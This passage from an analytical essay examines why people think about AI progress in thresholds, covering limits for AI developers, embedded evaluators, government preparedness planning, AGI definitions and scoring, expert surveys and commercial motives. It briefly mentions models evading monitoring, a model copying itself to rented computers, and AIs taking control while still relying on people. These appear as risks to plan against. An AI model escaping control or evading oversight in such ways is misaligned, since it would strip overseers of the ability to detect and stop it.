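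Kaplan also warns that developers could easily escape a limit by adjusting training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model any weaker. Even honest companies might respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for such training and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

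Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than it seems, because Pachocki wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan's extra measures are closer than perplexity to what people fear, but they are also harder to define, as Anthropic has found with its own threshold for research. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz considers perplexity a better basis for limits than computation, since much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using computation more efficiently.

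### Watching all the time

An evaluator who is always present doesn't need a threshold to know when to start. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees now have much the same access as its own staff, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators work within agreed limits, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

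METR's team took 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's research, long enough for time horizons to grow by about 60 percent at the current rate. Examiners already working inside a company are well placed to follow gradual change, because they can compare this month with last month and catch a change of slope early. However, bank examiners have power because a regulator can act on what they find. METR can publish a warning, but somebody else then has to set a threshold for how bad things must get before a company has to stop.

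### Preparing without a date

Governments can also prepare their response without settling when, or whether, AI will cross a particular threshold. Mengesha and colleagues take this approach from defence and disaster planning. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's register of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading Covid without symptoms. Planners might have depended less on guessing the right outbreak if they had asked what the country would need in many different ones.

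For AI, planners might ask what would happen if an unreleased model copied itself to rented computers tomorrow. Even without knowing how likely this is, they can work out who would detect it, which agency would be in charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

Mengesha and colleagues consider loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each danger, they collect scenarios covering all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone caused the crisis on purpose. They then score each government capability on whether it would apply in a scenario, whether the government could use it in time without preparation, whether anything else could replace it, whether it would work, and whether its side effects would be acceptable.

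In a pilot, most of the 13 capabilities would not have been available in time without preparation. The gap was larger for loss of control and concentration of power than for biological attacks and cyberattacks, where existing institutions could do more. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable, so a government missing any one of those 12 would fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ways of setting priorities, so a government could start on those two before agreeing on how likely each danger is or how much risk to accept.

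These results are only illustrative, because the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities, gave each at most two ratings and did the rating itself. Preparation also can't replace limits on development if some failures would leave nobody able to respond. But a government that has decided who can order a shutdown, and has rehearsed one, loses less if its threshold is in the wrong place.

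## Why people keep thinking in thresholds

People think about AI in thresholds partly because rules need lines that somebody can check, but this can't be the whole reason. Good and Vinge described an intelligence explosion and a singularity decades before anyone wrote rules for advanced AI. People who closely follow measurements of AI progress still ask when AGI will arrive, although those measurements show no obvious point where it would. There are several other possible explanations, and some are good reasons to think this way.

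### Human ability as the measuring stick

Ability has no natural unit, so people compare AI with humans, the only general intelligence they know. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)*, a history of the term AGI on jasmi.news, reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg considers human ability the most natural reference for judging how hard a task is. The comparison also matters to employers, who want to know whether a program or a person would do a job better for the money.

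Nothing suggests that progress changes when AI passes human level. Chess programs, for instance, kept improving steadily as they passed beginners and, decades later, champions. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s, calls human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

Goertzel and others wanted a name for the goal of building broadly capable machines, rather than programs that could only play chess or filter spam. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that the term AGI worked well while such machines were far away, because every definition pointed in roughly the same direction. She compares the concept to a cloud, which looks like one object only from a distance. AI might have met all the definitions at about the same time if it had improved evenly, but its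 abilities are so uneven that it now meets some and falls well short of others.

### Has AGI arrived?

Some commentators called OpenAI's o3 model AGI in April 2025. Later that year the policy analyst Dean Ball said that Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, argued that the evidence for human-level intelligence was already clear. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that people resist this conclusion partly because they hold machines to unfair, human-centred standards.

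OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Jensen Huang, the head of chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he was confident Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

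These people disagree less about what the models can do than about what should count as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were not very good, but they were general, so he thinks AGI arrived with them. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. On his view, AI could outperform people at every job and still fail to qualify because it learns so inefficiently.

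Testing doesn't settle the question either. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that researchers have no generally accepted definition or test of AGI, and that neither Brockman nor Huang named one. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the organisers' standard setup and 99.9 percent when the software preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The organisers said that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

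Toner observes that people mostly use the term to make one of two claims. Some predict a change of phase, after which the world will work differently. Others only mean that AI still has a long way to go. The second claim doesn't require a threshold, and a speaker could just say "AI far more capable than today's". Anyone making the first claim should name the milestone they have in mind and explain why it would change things.

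### A percentage instead of a date

A score could replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult. It scores ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth up to ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
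| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total's steady rise is weak evidence of when a model will reach 100. The total gained 30 points in about two and a half years, and at that rate it would reach 100 in early 2029. But GPT-5 made no gains over GPT-4 in memory storage, knowledge retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 points still missing.

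*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that using a theory psychologists developed for people prevents anyone from quietly dropping the abilities a model lacks after seeing its results. But the scale stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so models that have since proved famous conjectures can't score higher.

Another problem with averaging is that strong abilities can hide missing ones. A system that can't retain anything new could still score 90. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether such a system should count as generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also objects to taking a simple average.

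If we multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root instead of averaging them, a zero on any one would make the total zero. GPT-5 would then score 0 rather than 57. If it gained a single point for storing memories, the simple average would rise to 58, but the new total would rise from 0 to about 49. So a graded measure can reintroduce a sudden threshold, depending on how its designers combine the scores.

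Even the simple average has a threshold, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 percent means AGI. Google DeepMind's earlier scheme, described in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, sorts systems into six levels from "No AI" to "Superhuman", so it has five boundaries instead of one.

### Critics who draw a new line

People who dislike the term AGI often propose another threshold. Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that she tries to avoid the term because it is easy to water down. She would rather forecast a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, with their chips, factories, power stations and robots, could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

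This milestone is far more demanding than passing tests. The AIs would have to mine quartz, make chips, repair power lines and find new materials when the old ones ran out. Cotra thought they might be able to do all this within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Somebody who thinks we already have AGI may find that forecast absurd. Cotra likes the milestone partly because it brings out this disagreement about the future, which people can miss when they argue over the word AGI.

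The new line is clearly connected to danger, because AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own machines would also destroy themselves. But the line would be blurred in practice. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the work, people still do a few jobs, and nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage without them. She also warns against waiting for the line to be crossed before taking precautions, since AIs might take control while still relying on people for physical work.

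Toner's suggested milestones include self-sufficient AI, fully automated AI research and AI as adaptable as people, which are all thresholds too. They improve on "AGI" because each comes with a reason to expect a change, such as a feedback loop or permanent job losses, and people can debate whether that reason is sound.

### The lake that stopped freezing

People may also prefer thresholds because events are easier to notice than trends. A group at Princeton University began studying this after an undergraduate learned that the local lake no longer froze hard enough for skating. Residents missed the skating but might have overlooked the slow warming that ended it.

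*Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports an experiment in which people saw a graph of a fictional town's past winters. Some saw the temperature each winter, and others saw only whether the lake had frozen. The two sets of data had equally strong trends, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the researchers' own account of the study. Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

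People who saw the lake data rated the impact higher. Across the experiments, which had 799 participants, the difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent range: 0.26 to 0.54). If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61 percent of the time. The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although they hadn't seen any temperatures. The pattern also appeared with real records.

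In a follow-up with 398 people, those who saw yes-or-no data were more likely to report a sudden shift, and they agreed more closely on the year. The researchers call this shift an illusion, though they accept that the simpler graph and an emotional attachment to frozen lakes could also contribute.

Some of the suddenness may be real. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the winter's average temperature is below zero. Over 80 years, the expected average rises steadily from −2 to +2 degrees, and individual winters typically differ from it by about one degree.

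| Year | Expected winter average | Chance that the lake freezes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2° | 98% |
| 20 | −1° | 84% |
| 40 | 0° | 50% |
| 60 | +1° | 16% |
| 80 | +2° | 2% |

About seven-tenths of the ice loss happens in the middle 40 years, along with half of the warming. Someone who wants to skate is right to care more about the ice than about the average temperature, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the climate itself had changed abruptly around year 40.

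AI milestones turn a curve into the same kind of yes-or-no record, such as whether a program has beaten the world champion or a model has passed the bar exam. This may help explain why people remember such events better than the gradual gains that led to them. But the Princeton team studied weather graphs and found a moderate effect. The yes-or-no record is also a less convincing explanation of why researchers who plot AI's progress themselves still expect a threshold.

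### Expecting the old pace

People tend to underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by intuition. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria found that it was common for two-thirds of their participants to estimate less than a tenth of the correct value. For example, if a quantity has gone from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 in successive years, someone who expects it to keep rising by 4 a year will predict 28 five years later. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 256, and the difference may feel like a sudden break even though the growth rate never changed.

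Experts have recently underestimated AI too. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

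In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. By 8 May, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, METR had estimated 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

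Experts who understand exponentials could still make this second error. They may have expected exponential growth to continue and missed that it had sped up. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR first estimated in 2025.

Underestimating growth also explains only part of the habit. When the latest model is much better than people expected, they feel that AI has just crossed a threshold. But underestimating growth should make them less likely to predict a dramatic threshold soon. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected it later. Expecting a threshold soon doesn't seem to depend much on how well someone forecasts the next few months.

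### Surveys that ask for a year

Researchers who study expert opinion usually ask when AI will reach some milestone, and the answers become headlines about a date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,778 AI researchers such questions in autumn 2023. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation.

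These milestones are nearly equivalent, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2022 survey and in the 2016 survey that Yudkowsky cited.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the second group gave a later date. As in 2016, that group had first considered particular jobs, which may have pushed its date back. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some of the second group may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although they were told not to.

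The estimates also depended on the form of the answer. Some participants gave the year by which they saw a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied that a 50 percent chance was 34 years away.

The forecasts for AI's general ability also fit badly with those for particular tasks. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years, or until about 2050, to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Yet the forecasts for general ability had AI mastering every task three years earlier. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-checked proof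 of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, only three years after the survey.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Their forecasts for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. If researchers had based their forecasts for general ability on their forecasts for particular tasks, the general forecasts shouldn't have moved so much more. A precise-looking year such as 2047 may mostly reflect how close AGI felt to researchers at the time.

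The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey used a stricter definition. AGI had to beat nine out of ten professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The institute asked when most members of its panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen by 2100 would move the date with even odds to the late 2050s, so "AGI by 2050" would be misleading on its own.

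The institute also asked a question that didn't need a threshold. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Questions like this produce duller headlines, but they let people say that AI will matter a great deal without choosing a year when it starts to.

Surveys can reinforce the idea of a threshold without creating it. Researchers ask about dates partly because readers already want them, and partly because a common question lets researchers track opinion over time. Grace, in *FAQ*, explains that she keeps several versions of the questions because earlier answers were sensitive to wording. Using several versions doesn't remove the effect of wording, but it lets readers see how large that effect is.

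### Who gains from a finish line?

A company that says it is close to AGI can attract money, staff and attention. The psychologist Alison Gopnik called the term "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that definitions of AGI mainly suit the economic interests of the people using them, and that a vague promise of future abundance helps technology companies avoid accountability for what they do now.

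Some evidence supports this. Brockman announced the AGI era at a product launch, and Nvidia sells the chips that companies buy to pursue AGI. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in the contract with Microsoft and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term, which OpenAI could now use freely.

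Some observers thought the old contract gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since doing so would have limited Microsoft's rights. But OpenAI's president made the bold claim only once it no longer had that effect. This timing fits the marketing explanation, but OpenAI may also have avoided the word while using it might have led to a lawsuit, or may have had a much better model by then.

OpenAI doesn't always benefit from talk of a threshold. Altman said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, and he has recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Describing progress as gradual can also help a company, because it gives governments no obvious moment to step in.

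Campaigners can use a deadline to make people act. Sun compares AGI with the tipping points of climate politics, such as the 1.5 degrees of warming at which many people believe runaway change begins. She thinks such thresholds encourage people to ask "are we there yet?" and to swing between complacency and doom while the damage accumulates unevenly. But the Princeton researchers advise policymakers and journalists to present climate change through yes-or-no events, because people notice them more. A campaigner can follow that advice without distorting the trend, as long as nobody claims the event marks a sudden change in the climate.

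News outlets also need events to report. After ten days of mathematical and scientific results, VentureBeat asked in a headline whether the singularity was upon us, and answered in the introduction that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". A report that AI was improving at about the expected rate would have attracted fewer readers.

This shows that people have motives for talking about thresholds, but not how much those motives matter. The idea predates the money, since Goertzel's circle adopted the term AGI when research on thinking machines was unfashionable. Chen and colleagues are university researchers with no model to sell. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 could have gained a lot of publicity by announcing that Astra had passed their test for AGI, but they declined to. A proper test of the theory would compare how often companies talk about AGI before launches and funding rounds with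 how often they do at other times, and with how often independent researchers do.

### Accurate, useful or merely appealing

Some thresholds would exist even if nobody had a word for them. Self-improving research would accelerate or slow down depending on the strength of its feedback, and a population of AIs either could or couldn't survive without people. Human ability is also a threshold of this kind for a particular job, because an employer may switch to AI when it becomes the better buy. Human-level general intelligence is not, because AI passes people at different skills years apart.

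Other thresholds are useful even though people chose where to put them. A law needs a line that inspectors can check. Forecasters need a fixed milestone to find out who was right. "AGI" was a handy name for a distant goal. Such a threshold only has to be clear enough for its purpose. "AGI" no longer is, now that some people think it has arrived and others think it is decades away.

The remaining explanations account only for the appeal of threshold thinking. Recording results as yes or no makes progress look more abrupt than it is, fast growth keeps surprising people, and companies and news organisations profit from announcing milestones. People would probably talk about thresholds for these reasons even if AI had none, so the idea's popularity is very weak evidence that it is true. Its popularity isn't evidence that it is false either, since companies can advertise real changes and people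 can be shocked by them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AGI is not a milestone is a good objection to the label, but it doesn't refute every claim people use the label to make. Someone who says that everything will change "after AGI" might mean that AI will take over AI research, that employers will no longer need people, or only that the next model will be impressive, and each of these claims needs different evidence.
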